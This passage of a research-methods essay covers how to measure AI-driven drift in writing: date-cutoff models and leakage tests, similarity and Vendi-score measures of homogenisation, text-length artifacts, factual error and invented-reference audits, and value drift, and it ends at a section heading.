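Several groups have already trained models on text from before a fixed date. Kocur and Luo and colleagues describe the main ones:

| Model | Cut-off dates | Training text | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiMaGPT | Twelve models, 2011 to 2022 | English Wikipedia and news | Forecasting tests without knowledge of the outcome |
| ChronoGPT | Yearly, 1999 to 2024 | Text available by each date | The same, mainly for finance |
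| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 260 billion tokens of English | Studying a model without access to later events |
| Ranke-4B | Several, 1913 to 1946 | 80 billion tokens | Research in history and the social sciences |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 54 billion tokens of English | Research in the humanities, social sciences and language technology |

A model trained on text about the 2008 crash could seem to predict it, so testing forecasts on past events requires a model that wasn't trained on text about them. Much of the work on models trained on dated text comes from finance for this reason.

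### Testing for leaked later text

Because historical collections often contain wrongly dated texts, developers also test the finished model. Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and measured the surprisal of a short description of each. Surprisal began to rise around the cut-off dates of the historical models, while for Llama 3.1, a modern model, it stayed flat or fell slightly.

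They also asked the models to explain 1,744 of the events and say when they had happened. The better of the two chat versions of TypewriterLM answered 6.2% of the questions about events before its cut-off fully correctly, and 0.1% of those about later events. The low score on later events is only weak evidence against leakage, because the model also fails most questions about events that it should have read about. If it did equally well on leaked events, its training data would contain about 0.1 / 6.2 ≈ 1.6% of the later ones. A very weak model would pass this test even if later text had leaked into its training data. TimeCapsuleLLM, which has a cut-off of 1875, got no questions right from either period.

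Luo and colleagues traced two leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals and other serials that the catalogue dated by the year each series began. They also report that Talkie-1930 can name who was US president in 1936.

Liu tested models of classical Chinese by prompting them with a list of emperors' reign names, in order, ending with the one current in 1840. A model trained on badly dated books continued with the name of the next reign, which began in 1851. Its replacement, trained on the re-dated corpus, went back to earlier names.

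Liu also measured surprisal on official histories compiled after the cut-off. Relative to a modern model's, the replacement model's surprisal was 38% higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820, but it rose gradually from the 1770s instead of jumping at 1840. The court chronicles in the training data end in 1820, so Liu compared two smaller models, one of which had later court records added to its training data. Adding these records reduced the rise from 33% to 16%, and the two models' scores began to diverge in the 1820s, where the added records start. Surprisal therefore depends on which sources a model was trained on as well as on the date, and a baseline with few government pages would make later government pages look as if they had drifted. None of Liu's tests on the model detected the later material that a search of the corpus had found, so passing them does not prove that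 a model is free of later text.

For a study of drift, leaked style matters more than leaked facts, and tests based on events don't measure it. The most likely source is instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to answer requests, because developers often use examples written by a recent chatbot. Luo and colleagues avoided this by taking all the answers from old documents, but GPT-1900, another historical model, was tuned on answers from modern models. The safest choice is a base model, which has had no instruction tuning.

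### A proposal for measuring drift

No published study seems to have used a model with a date cut-off to measure drift caused by AI. In the closest work, Fittschen and colleagues (cited by Fedorova and colleagues) trained small models on separate periods of English to discover changes in the language. The yearly models are more promising for measuring AI-driven drift than TypewriterLM and Talkie-1930, which would be of little use because a century of other changes would hide any effect of chatbots.

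Suppose researchers score text from three years after each model's cut-off and subtract the score for held-out text from before the cut-off. The gap is 0.20, 0.22 and 0.21 bits per word for models with cut-offs in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and 0.35 for the 2021 model, tested on text from 2024. The usual three-year gap is about 0.21 bits, which leaves 0.14 unexplained. The earlier models serve as placebo tests if all the models are the same size and were trained on similar amounts and kinds of text. The researchers would also have to repeat the calculation without names and topic words, because "ChatGPT" was itself a new topic.

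### Why the measuring model must stay frozen

Replacing an old measuring model with a newer, better one can hide drift, because the newer model has been trained on later text. If the 2021 model gives 5.6 bits for the baseline and 6.05 for text from 2025, a model trained in 2026 might give 5.4 for both because it has learned the drift. Llama's flat scores for events of every period show the same effect.

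The rule also applies to models that supply embeddings. Fedorova and colleagues warn that when their models suggest substitutes for words in texts from 2011–2015, they can include names that first appeared later. Miletić and Falk analysed uses in context with ModernBERT, which came out after ChatGPT. They used it for both periods, but it may separate the newer uses more finely than the older ones. BERT is a convenient alternative because it predates even GPT-2, but it is weaker on words that are new since 2018. A result would be more convincing if it held with both models.

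Some researchers now ask a chatbot whether two uses of a word have the same sense, an approach that *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts* (2026) reviews. This is risky for a long-running study because a company can change or withdraw the chatbot. A model with downloadable weights can instead be stored with the baseline, along with its hash, tokenizer, and all its settings.

Word2vec needs new training for each period, so researchers freeze the procedure instead of the model. They keep the same software version, settings and amount of text. If researchers have to replace an instrument, they should score every period again with the new one, because figures from different models are not comparable.

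## Measuring whether writing is becoming more alike

Word counts can show that "underscore" has become more common, but they can't show that texts have become more alike. If every writer swapped one favourite word for another, usage would drift while the differences between writers stayed the same. To detect homogenisation, researchers have to compare texts with one another. They use five main kinds of measure:

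| Measure | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Average pairwise similarity | Averages the similarity between the embeddings of every pair of texts | Whether all the texts are somewhat alike or a few are near-copies |
| Vendi score | Estimates how many different texts a collection effectively contains | Differences that the embeddings do not capture |
| Vocabulary richness | Divides the number of different words in a text by its total number of words | Likeness between texts, since a thousand identical essays could all have a rich vocabulary |
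| Compression ratio | Divides a file's size after compression by its original size | Texts that make the same point in different words |
| Differences between authors | Tests how often a program can tell who wrote a text, or which group the writer belongs to | Convergence within a group that is still easy to recognise |

To calculate the average similarity, researchers first scale each text's embedding to length 1. If *s* is the sum of all *n* embeddings, then:

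average similarity = (|*s*|² − *n*) / (*n* × (*n* − 1))

This gives the same result as averaging over every pair, so a million texts don't require half a trillion comparisons.

Very different collections of texts can have the same average similarity. Suppose four texts are two pairs of exact copies, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0 between the pairs. Two of the six possible pairings are identical, so the average is 0.33. Four texts that all moderately resemble one another, with a similarity of 0.33 for every pairing, have the same average.

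The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in 2023, distinguishes these cases. Researchers put the similarities in a square table with one row and one column per text, divide every entry by *n*, and calculate the table's eigenvalues, *λ*. These add up to 1 and indicate how evenly the texts are spread over independent directions. Then:

Vendi score = exp(−sum of *λ* × ln *λ*)

The score ranges from 1, if all four texts are identical, to 4, if they have nothing in common. It is 2 for the two pairs of copies and about 3.5 for the other four texts.

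Compression programs such as gzip replace a repeated string with a reference to its earlier occurrence. If researchers compress each page separately, they measure only repetition within pages. Compressing many pages together also detects phrases the pages share, but gzip finds only repeats within the previous 32 kilobytes, or about 5,000 words.

Researchers can't tell from any of these numbers what has disappeared. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) therefore count how often each of 48 topics comes up in language models' answers about climate change. Researchers could make the same count in articles from before and after ChatGPT's release.

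### Matching samples for size, length and topic

A larger sample tends to look more diverse on the Vendi score, which can't exceed the number of texts, but less diverse on counts of shared phrases, because each extra text is another chance to find a match. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) covers 14,262 papers from CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction, which grew from 72 papers in 1982 to 1,703 in 2026. To keep the sample size equal when comparing shared phrasing across years, it draws 25 papers from each year, uses the first 2,000 words of each, and averages the results of 60 such draws.

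They also had to remove the publisher's copyright notice. The notice is identical in every paper, but the amount of it that ended up in the extracted text varied from year to year, so leaving it in created a false decline in shared phrasing.

Text length matters even more. The typical CHI paper grew from about 2,700 words to 11,000, which alone would lower its vocabulary richness. Averaging the richness of every 500-word stretch avoids this problem.

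Length can also distort embeddings. Liu and Shu (2026) showed this in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, which re-examined an earlier study by one of them. That study had compared two political forums on Reddit and concluded that conservatives' comments became more alike after December 2022, by 0.0081 relative to the earlier trend. Liu and Shu took 20,000 long comments and made two versions of each, one cut to 10 words and the other to 150. With the original study's embedding model, the average similarity was 0.904 for the short versions and 0.968 for the long ones, a difference about eight times the reported effect.

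Conservatives' comments shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, and similarity fell along with length. Both then levelled off. This left similarity above its earlier downward trend, which looked like the start of homogenisation.

To measure the effect of length, Liu and Shu ran a placebo test in which they replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, from any forum and any month. The replacements matched the originals only in length, yet they reproduced 81% of the reported difference between conservatives and liberals. *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026) withdraws the original claim.

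Researchers can correct for text length by sorting the texts into five length bands, calculating the average similarity within each band, and averaging the five results. With this correction, the Reddit effect was no longer significant under any of three embedding models. The correction is still needed with a better embedding model, because even one trained specifically to compare sentences was sensitive to length. Liu and Shu reviewed 12 studies that track similarity over time, including the original Reddit study, and found none that clearly adjusted for length.

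Texts also look alike when they discuss the same news. Liu and Shu checked 30 political events in the United States and found that comments in different threads became more similar for about two weeks after each event. The largest jump in the liberal forum came in the week of October 7, 2023. A simple comparison of the years before and after ChatGPT's release would count that jump as homogenisation. Comparing only texts on the same topic avoids this error, but it requires a baseline with enough texts on each topic.

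### New websites from 2022 to 2025

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, looked for signs that writing across the English-language web was becoming more alike. For each month from August 2022 to May 2025, they aimed to sample 10,000 web addresses that the Wayback Machine had first saved that month, at most one per site. They used the earliest saved copy of each page and kept only English pages whose longest paragraph had at least 100 words. By the first half of 2025, Pangram's commercial detector classed about 35% of new sites as machine-written or machine-assisted, up from almost none before ChatGPT.

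They then checked whether other features of the pages rose or fell with the monthly level of AI text. The p-value is the chance of a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if the feature and the level of AI text were unrelated and the months were independent.

| Feature | Measure | Correlation with AI text | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar content | Average pairwise similarity of embeddings | 0.47 | 0.004 |
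| Positive tone | Share of pages a classifier labels positive | 0.56 | 0.0003 |
| Similar style | Overlap in three-character sequences | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Links to other pages | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 |
| Repetition | Gzip compression ratio | −0.02 | 0.89 |

A test of factual errors found no significant correlation either.

Pages that the detector attributed to AI had an average similarity of 0.0701, 33% higher than the 0.0526 for other pages. Their average score for positive tone was about twice as high (0.70 against 0.34). Differences in the type of page may explain some of this. If people use AI mostly for marketing, AI pages would be more alike and more positive in tone than a mixture of news, blogs and forums, even if people had written all of them. Dolezal and colleagues do not describe matching the pages by topic or type of site.

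The null results are weak evidence that nothing changed. With about 34 monthly values, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.34 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest change in style. Three-character sequences such as "the" and "ing" are also a crude measure of style, and a compression ratio calculated for each page separately can't detect similarity between pages. In the survey that accompanied the study, 83% of about 300 American adults agreed that distinct writing styles are disappearing online, an impression the web data neither confirm nor refute.

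Only four months of the series behind the positive results come before ChatGPT, so it can't show whether pages were already becoming more alike or more cheerful. Any two quantities that both rise over the same three years will be correlated, whatever the cause. Neighbouring months also tend to resemble each other, so 34 of them contain less information than 34 independent observations, and the true p-values are probably higher than the reported ones.

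Liu and Shu's simulations show that this kind of error can be serious. They tested for a sudden change in monthly series that had none. Even with a method meant to account for the similarity between neighbouring months, 10% to 15% of the tests gave a significant result, when only 5% should have. Starting the series several years earlier and correlating month-to-month changes instead of levels would give a much stronger test.

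### How much AI pages change the average

Even if AI pages are 33% more alike than other pages, the web as a whole becomes only slightly more uniform. At an AI share of 35%, both pages in a random pair come from AI only 12% of the time (0.35 × 0.35). The average similarity of the whole web is:

average = 0.35² × AI–AI similarity + 2 × 0.35 × 0.65 × AI–human similarity + 0.65² × human–human similarity

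Dolezal and colleagues do not report how similar AI pages are to human ones. If we assume a value of 0.055:

average = 0.1225 × 0.0701 + 0.455 × 0.055 + 0.4225 × 0.0526 ≈ 0.0558

That is only about 6% above the 0.0526 for human pages alone. The result depends heavily on the assumed value, because mixed pairs are the most common kind:

| Assumed AI–human similarity | Average for the whole web | Change from human pages alone |
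|---|---|---|
| 0.045 | 0.0513 | −2% |
| 0.055 | 0.0558 | +6% |
| 0.0614 | 0.0587 | +12% |

The last row is the highest possible value, apart from sampling error. Each group has a centre, the average of its embeddings, and the squared distance between the two centres is:

squared distance = AI–AI similarity + human–human similarity − 2 × AI–human similarity

A squared distance can't be negative, so the AI–human similarity can't exceed the average of the AI–AI and human–human similarities. In the first row, AI pages are very similar to one another, but they differ so much from human pages that adding them makes the web more varied.

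Readers may notice more uniformity than these averages indicate, because they seldom read random pairs of pages. Repeated phrasing is easier to spot when the pages share a subject, as when someone compares ten reviews of the same vacuum cleaner.

The calculation also assumes that human pages stay as they were, so it covers only replacement. If people were adopting chatbots' habits, the similarity among human pages would rise too. Dolezal and colleagues' figure of 0.0526 combines all the months, so it can't show whether that happened.

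### The case for homogenisation

In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) review earlier research and argue that language models make writing more alike. They begin with the training data, which contain too much text from dominant languages and cultures. Models learn to predict likely words, so they produce fewer rare expressions, and training on people's preferences narrows the output further. Millions of people then use the same few models and absorb their phrasing. They think even people who only read machine text may be affected, because people tend to match the tone of what they reply to.

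They are concerned about more than style because a person's wording carries clues to age, region and personality. They also argue that groups solve problems better when their members think differently. One study they cite found that college application essays written by models varied less than human ones and resembled those of wealthier applicants.

There is good evidence that models repeat themselves. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended questions. For most questions, the average similarity was already above 0.7 after the first stage of instruction tuning. In another experiment, they trained a model on examples that included a metaphor comparing time to a sandwich. When they asked it for metaphors about time, it still compared time to a river most often, in 48% of its answers.

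Most web pages are written to answer different questions, which helps explain why the similarity among AI pages in Dolezal and colleagues' sample is much lower. Researchers also can't conclude from repetitive model output alone that people's writing has converged. They need to compare people who write with a model to people who write without one.

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested whether AI suggestions make writing more alike, with 60 participants in India and 58 in the United States. Each participant wrote four short texts in English, one each about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and one asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Some received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed, and the rest wrote unaided.

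| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between Indian and American texts | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Texts whose writer's country a program identified correctly | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| The same for the leave request alone | 82.9% | 60% |

Texts from the same country also became more alike, though by less than texts from different countries did. When people used AI to write the leave request emails, the program's accuracy fell to only a little better than guessing. That task doesn't call for the names of local dishes or festivals, so the AI's suggestions seem to have changed how people wrote as well as what they chose to write about.

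Using AI shifted Indians' writing towards that of unaided Americans more than it shifted Americans' writing towards that of unaided Indians. The model's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi. No Indian participant chose sushi without AI, but sushi appeared in three of the texts written with AI.

Measuring only vocabulary richness would have made the writing look more varied. Indian participants used a wider variety of words with AI than without, which brought them level with the Americans, but the two groups' writing also became harder to tell apart.

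The experiment is small, and its significance tests treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent although they come from only 118 people. The model supplied about half the characters in the Indian texts and 42% of those in the American ones, so much of the convergence could come from the suggested words. Agarwal and colleagues did not ask participants to write again without the tool, so the results don't show whether anyone kept the new habits.

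Doshi and Hauser's finding that AI-generated ideas made people's stories more alike held up when Liu and Shu re-analysed the 293 stories with three other embedding models. But the effect reversed when they applied a common correction, which subtracts the average embedding from each text's embedding and scales the result to length 1. The stories written with AI ideas were closer to the average, so scaling enlarged small, mostly random differences between them. Researchers who use this correction should also report the uncorrected result.

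Abstracts offer some non-experimental evidence. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found weaker traces of authors' native languages in abstracts written after language models arrived than in earlier ones. When a model rewrote the abstracts, the traces weakened by more than the difference between the two periods. The study treats that larger drop as an upper limit, since few authors have a model rewrite everything.

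### Results from 2026 that show no loss

Kosch and colleagues found no lasting homogenisation in CHI papers. Vocabulary became more varied, and sentence lengths varied as much as before. The papers began to share more phrases in 2021, but none published before 2024 could have been written with ChatGPT. By 2026, shared phrasing had returned to its historical level. If the researchers had compared against only a few years of earlier papers, they might have mistaken this temporary rise for an effect of chatbots.

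Their vocabulary findings are weak evidence of whether papers resemble one another, for the same reason as in the Indian texts. The phrase count tests this directly but covers only the openings of papers from one conference. It would also miss similar arguments made in different words.

After correcting for length, Liu and Shu found no sudden rise in similarity within either political camp on Reddit after ChatGPT's release. They also studied 575,000 answers on eight Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. On two technical sites, the uncorrected similarity measure jumped after November 2022. But answers had also become longer, and the length placebo reproduced the whole jump.

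These results don't contradict the experiments, in which everyone in the AI group used the same model for the same task. On a real forum, some people don't use AI, and the rest ask different models for different things. How people use AI also matters. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had a model revise student essays. The revisions reduced some differences between the essays and increased others, depending partly on the instructions.

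### When groups converge internally but move apart

An overall average can stay the same while writing changes a great deal. Suppose that half the writers on a site start using a chatbot and pick up its style. The other half dislike that style and avoid anything that sounds like it, so they too become more alike. Here are some invented figures:

| | Baseline | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity among chatbot users | 0.060 | 0.070 |
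| Similarity among the others | 0.060 | 0.070 |
| Similarity between the two groups | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Average over all pairs | 0.0575 | 0.0575 |
| Squared distance between the groups' centres | 0.010 | 0.050 |

Pairs within each group became more similar, and pairs across groups became less similar by the same amount. Each kind makes up half of all pairs, so the overall average is unchanged. The two changes are visible only when each kind is averaged separately.

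Groups can also converge for reasons unrelated to AI. In r/AskConservatives, one of the two Reddit forums, the squared distance between left-wing and right-wing users' comments fell from 0.0145 in 2019 to 0.0018 in 2022, then stayed flat. A study that compared only 2019 with 2025 would have found that the two groups had become much more alike, and might have attributed the change to chatbots.

To measure whether groups are starting to write more alike, researchers need to know which group each baseline text belongs to. The groups might be countries, native languages, political camps or publications, and the labels should come from records made at the time. Guessing the labels later from the text is risky, because the guesses become less accurate as the groups converge. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, a program that guessed each writer's country would have mislabelled 9% of the texts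 written without AI and 17% of those written with it. A study comparing chatbot users with non-users has to follow the same people over time, because nobody could know in 2019 who would use a chatbot in 2025.

Each text's provenance record should also give its length and topic. The author field matters too, because a few prolific writers can produce a false trend. Similarity among the Reddit conservatives fell between 2019–2020 and 2021–2022 even after correction for length, but less than a third of that fall came from unrelated comments becoming less alike. The rest came from a few busy authors and threads making up a smaller share of the comments.

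Studies of individual style need a baseline with several texts by each author, preferably on different subjects. With only one text per author, researchers can't tell whether two authors differ in style or merely wrote about different things.

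## Measuring factual drift

A baseline corpus can show what people stated as fact in 2019, but not whether they were right. Studies from 2000 and 2008, cited in *CheckIfExist* (2026), found inaccuracies in 25% to 54% of the references they checked in published papers. A 2017 review by Mogull, cited in *sciwrite-lint* (2026), put the rate of quotation errors at 14.5%. In most of these errors, the cited source did not support the statement.

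Other old statements were correct when written but are wrong now. Astronomers knew of 82 moons of Saturn at the end of 2019 and 274 by March 2025, so a page from 2025 that still gives 82 matches the baseline but is out of date. Conversely, if fewer texts now repeat the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, later text has moved away from the baseline and become more accurate.

### Three kinds of claims

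Researchers therefore need to decide how each claim ought to behave over time before they look at the later sample:

| Kind of claim | Example | What counts as factual drift |
|---|---|---|
| Should stay fixed | "Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in July 1969" | More texts give another date |
| Should change with events | "The UK is a member of the European Union" (true until January 31, 2020) | Texts take longer than they used to to catch up with events |
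| In dispute | "Moderate drinking protects the heart" | Texts move to one side without new evidence |

Researchers should count outdated claims separately from invented ones, because the two would rise for different reasons. A language model that doesn't look things up has only the information in its training data, which goes out of date.

For a disputed claim, researchers can count how many texts assert it, deny it or report the disagreement. Suppose half the texts on the subject mentioned the disagreement in 2019 and only a tenth do now. If the evidence hasn't changed, the drop is drift, even if nobody can show that any single text is wrong.

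### Comparing claims from two periods

The comparison has five steps:

1. Choose the claims. A fixed list shows what has happened to particular facts, while a random draw from whatever the texts assert gives an overall error rate. A list of facts that chatbots are known to get wrong will exaggerate the drift.
2. Find passages about each claim in both periods by searching for the subject. In the earlier example of the MS-DOS program with a built-in game, a search for "Connect Four" would find every answer, but a search for "Excel 95" would find only one of the wrong ones.
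3. Record what each passage does with the claim. It may assert it, deny it, or attribute it to someone without taking a side. The people doing this should not know the passage's date.
4. Have someone else establish what was true, or what the evidence supported, on each date. They should use sources from that time which don't depend on the texts under study, such as official records.
5. Compare the error rates and the variety of claims, allowing for the earlier trend.

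The error rate should be the share of passages that get a fact wrong, out of those that take a position on it. If the number of pages with a false claim doubles from 20 to 40 while the number of pages on the subject doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, readers see more errors, but the texts are no less accurate because the share of pages with the false claim is still 2%.

### Human judges and model judges

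Using a language model to check thousands of claims avoids the expense of checking them by hand, but the model may have learned the same errors from the same web pages. If the true error rate rises from 2% to 4%, and the model catches every old error but misses all the new ones, the measured error rate will be 2% in both periods. A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes.

A frozen model would not learn the drift, but it would lack information about events after its training. Models are more useful for finding passages and splitting them into separate claims. Human judges should decide disputed cases and passages with irony or quotation, and check a random sample of the model's verdicts from each period, including claims it marked as true. They also need dated sources, because someone who searches the web in 2026 may find ten copies of the same error and take them for confirmation.

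### How many claims a study needs

Errors are usually rare, so it takes a lot of claims to detect a change in how common they are. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates, then:

claims per period = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For a rise from 2.0% to 2.6%:

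7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0253) / 0.006² ≈ 9,800 claims per period

| Rise in the error rate | Claims needed per period |
|---|---|
| 2.0% to 2.6% | 9,800 |
| 2.0% to 3.0% | 3,800 |
| 2.0% to 4.0% | 1,100 |

With 1,000 claims per period, a study would detect the rise to 2.6% only about one time in seven.

These figures hold only if claims are independent and judges make no mistakes. Claims from the same page tend to be right or wrong together, and a design effect of 1.4 would raise the required number of claims per period from 9,800 to about 13,700. Judges' mistakes would increase it more. If judges catch 80% of false claims and wrongly reject 3% of true ones, the measured rates are 4.5% and 5.0% instead of 2.0% and 2.6%. The study would then need about 33,000 claims per period, because the gap is smaller and the sampling noise is greater.

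### The fact test on new websites

Dolezal and colleagues also used their monthly samples of new websites to test whether factual errors became more common as AI text spread. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, extracted up to five checkable claims from each page. Fifty people recruited online then searched for evidence and marked each claim as supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence, or having conflicting evidence. Each month's error rate was the share of claims marked as refuted.

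Months with more AI text had slightly fewer errors, but the correlation was weak (−0.19, p = 0.27) and could easily be due to chance.

The test was much too small to detect a modest rise. According to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*, each person checked claims from five pages, which makes about 250 pages in all. That is at most 1,250 claims, or about 37 a month. Dolezal and colleagues don't report the average error rate, but if it was 2%, the checkers refuted fewer than one claim a month on average.

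Suppose the true error rate had doubled from 2% to 4% in step with the growth of AI text. With so few claims, the expected correlation would be only about 0.2, below the roughly 0.34 needed for significance, and the test would have missed the doubling about four times in five. The error rate would have had to rise to almost 9% for an 80% chance of detection.

The negative correlation is evidence against a very large rise. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.50 to 0.16. Under the same assumptions, the upper end corresponds to a rise from 2% to 3.5%.

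The date of checking may also have affected the result. A price or office-holder that was correct in 2022 can look wrong to someone who checks it years later, which would inflate the error rate of the oldest pages and hide a rise in errors over time. The test also counts only claims that people could refute, and Dolezal told 404 Media that AI might be adding claims that nobody can check. The series contains no text from before 2022.

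### Invented references

References are easier to check than most claims because the cited work either exists or it doesn't. For *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked up 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Their data begin in January 2020, which gives them a baseline from before language models were widely used.

Zhao and colleagues searched for each reference's title in two large databases, used a model to remove items that weren't academic references, and looked up the rest in Google Scholar. Some references had always failed to match, mostly because of formatting problems or gaps in the databases. That failure rate was fairly stable until late 2022, so they treated it as the normal level and counted only the excess above it, which meant they did not have to decide whether any particular reference was invented.

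By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.21% of references on the biology preprint site bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central (an archive of full biomedical papers), 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in social science and law. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued. The excess was spread thinly over many papers and was larger in those whose abstracts showed more signs of model use. Delays in adding new publications to databases could account for some of the recent failures to find references, but would not easily explain the link with model use.

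This is probably the best direct evidence of factual drift so far, though it covers only one kind of error. It leaves out real references that don't support the statements they are cited for, an error that may be more common.

*Fabricated citations*, a better-known audit by Maxim Topaz and colleagues, appeared as a letter to The Lancet in May 2026. It found that one in 2,828 biomedical papers had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The audit starts in January 2023, so it has no baseline from before ChatGPT. Topaz says in an interview (林, 2026, *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*) that biomedical papers take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication. Most papers published in the first months of 2023 should therefore have been written before ChatGPT, but the full-year figure mixes them with later ones. Topaz also stresses that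 the audit established the rise but not its cause, and names paper mills, which sell ready-made papers, as another contributor.

The two studies' counts differ widely. According to the University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the audit, Topaz's team found 4,046 fabricated references in just over three years of papers. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone. Much of the gap probably arises because the audit kept only references with a PubMed identifier, which a wholly invented reference is less likely to have. Zhao and colleagues' estimate may also include some real works that are hard to find. Both studies show a steep rise from mid-2024, so the timing of the rise is much more certain than the number of fabricated references.

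A third audit found invented references in 0.28% of papers from three language technology conferences in 2024 and 2.59% in 2025, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). The audit has no data from earlier years for comparison.

### Errors that come back as sources

Errors became harder to remove once other texts cited them long before chatbots existed. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) recounts cases, described by Dalby in 2009, in which news media repeated false information from Wikipedia, and Wikipedia then presented it as verified. Scholars also copy references from one another. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (2025), by the librarian aarontay, cites a 2003 estimate that only about 20% of those who cite a paper have read it.

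Invented references now spread in a similar way. *sciwrite-lint* mentions one that appeared in 16 independent papers. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of works in Google Scholar that match no real publication but appear in other papers' reference lists. Someone who looks up such a reference may conclude that the work exists. Zhao and colleagues' check could also miss such references, because it accepted a title if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it.

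On Wikipedia, claims missing from the real sources they cite seem to be a bigger problem than fake sources. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, a January 2026 post by Wiki Education, a nonprofit that trains new editors, reports that Pangram's AI detector flagged 178 of 3,078 new articles from its courses. None of the flagged articles predated ChatGPT. Only 7% of them had fake sources, but more than two thirds contained statements that were missing from the real sources they cited.

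Wiki Education did not check the unflagged articles in the same way, so nobody knows how often its human writers make this mistake. Mogull's 14.5% is a share of journal citations, not of articles, so it can't be used instead. Checking 178 of the programme's articles from 2019, with the same staff and rules, would provide a baseline.

English Wikipedia banned adding chatbot text in March 2026. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) reports that the flagged share of text from the organisation's student programme peaked in spring 2025 and had fallen to just above 10% by July 2026. The fall began after the organisation started warning participants in mid-2025.

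Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, simulated models writing articles from earlier model-written articles. Four models wrote about 12 facts over several rounds, using outside material in which most items gave a false version. In one condition, they also received the previous round's articles. By the last round, this had raised the share of articles containing the complete false claim by 7.29 percentage points but lowered the share endorsing it by 8.33 points. The articles increasingly repeated the false claim as something people say. A study that counted only outright assertions would have recorded an improvement, so judges should record attributed claims separately. The simulation included no human writers or baseline text.

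None of this work follows a chatbot's error from Wikipedia into the press and back, though dated copies would make that possible. If a statement entered Wikipedia in March 2024, the news article now cited for it appeared in June 2024, and no earlier source contains the statement, the journalist may well have taken it from Wikipedia.

### The variety of claims

Texts can also become less informative without any rise in errors, if they all repeat the same few facts. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, tested chatbot answers for this by measuring epistemic diversity, the variety of claims about the world. They gave 27 models 200 kinds of request about each of 155 topics, had another model split the answers into 70 million claims, and grouped claims that meant the same thing. They then applied the Vendi score formula, using each group's share of the claims in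 place of the eigenvalues. Four equally common claims score 4, but the score falls to about 2.6 if one makes up 70% of the total and the other three 10% each.

Like the Vendi score, this one tends to be higher for larger samples. Taking equal numbers of claims doesn't fix this, because 1,000 claims may cover nearly all of a repetitive model's range but only a small part of a varied one's. Wright and colleagues therefore estimated coverage, the share of a source's output that belongs to groups already in the sample, which is roughly 1 minus the share of claims that occur only once. They then cut the larger samples down until all had about the same coverage.

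Newer models gave more diverse answers in every family except Qwen. GPT-5 scored highest among the models, at 2,621, but the top 40 Google results for each topic scored 3,110. Models that could draw on search results gave more diverse answers, and larger models gave less diverse ones.

The Google search dates from January 1, 2026, so the web pages may include machine-written text. Because the study compares chatbots with today's web and has no baseline from before 2022, it can't show whether the web itself has narrowed. Researchers could test this by applying the same method to pages on the same topics from 2019 and 2025.

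Researchers would need to report error rates alongside the diversity score. If 1,000 pages once gave five different dates for a battle and now all give the right one, diversity has fallen from as high as 5 down to 1 because the pages have become more accurate. The score would fall just as far if the pages now all gave the same wrong date.

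## Measuring value drift

A baseline corpus records only the values that texts express, and a text can express a view its author does not hold. A speechwriter argues for a client's policies, and someone who has a chatbot make a complaint more polite may be as angry as before. Most people also publish very little, so even sincere texts can differ from what their society believes. Researchers need surveys or experiments to find out whether people's own values have changed. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on the claim in its title, which a comparison of old and new texts could neither confirm nor refute.

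Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) use "value drift" in another sense in *Value Drifts*, to mean changes in the positions a model takes during training. They asked models 550 questions on 11 topics at successive stages of training. Training on one dataset made a small Llama model much more neutral on immigration, while another dataset made it more favourable towards it. These changes may cause drift in published text, but they are a different quantity and can occur before anyone has used the model.

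### Moral word lists

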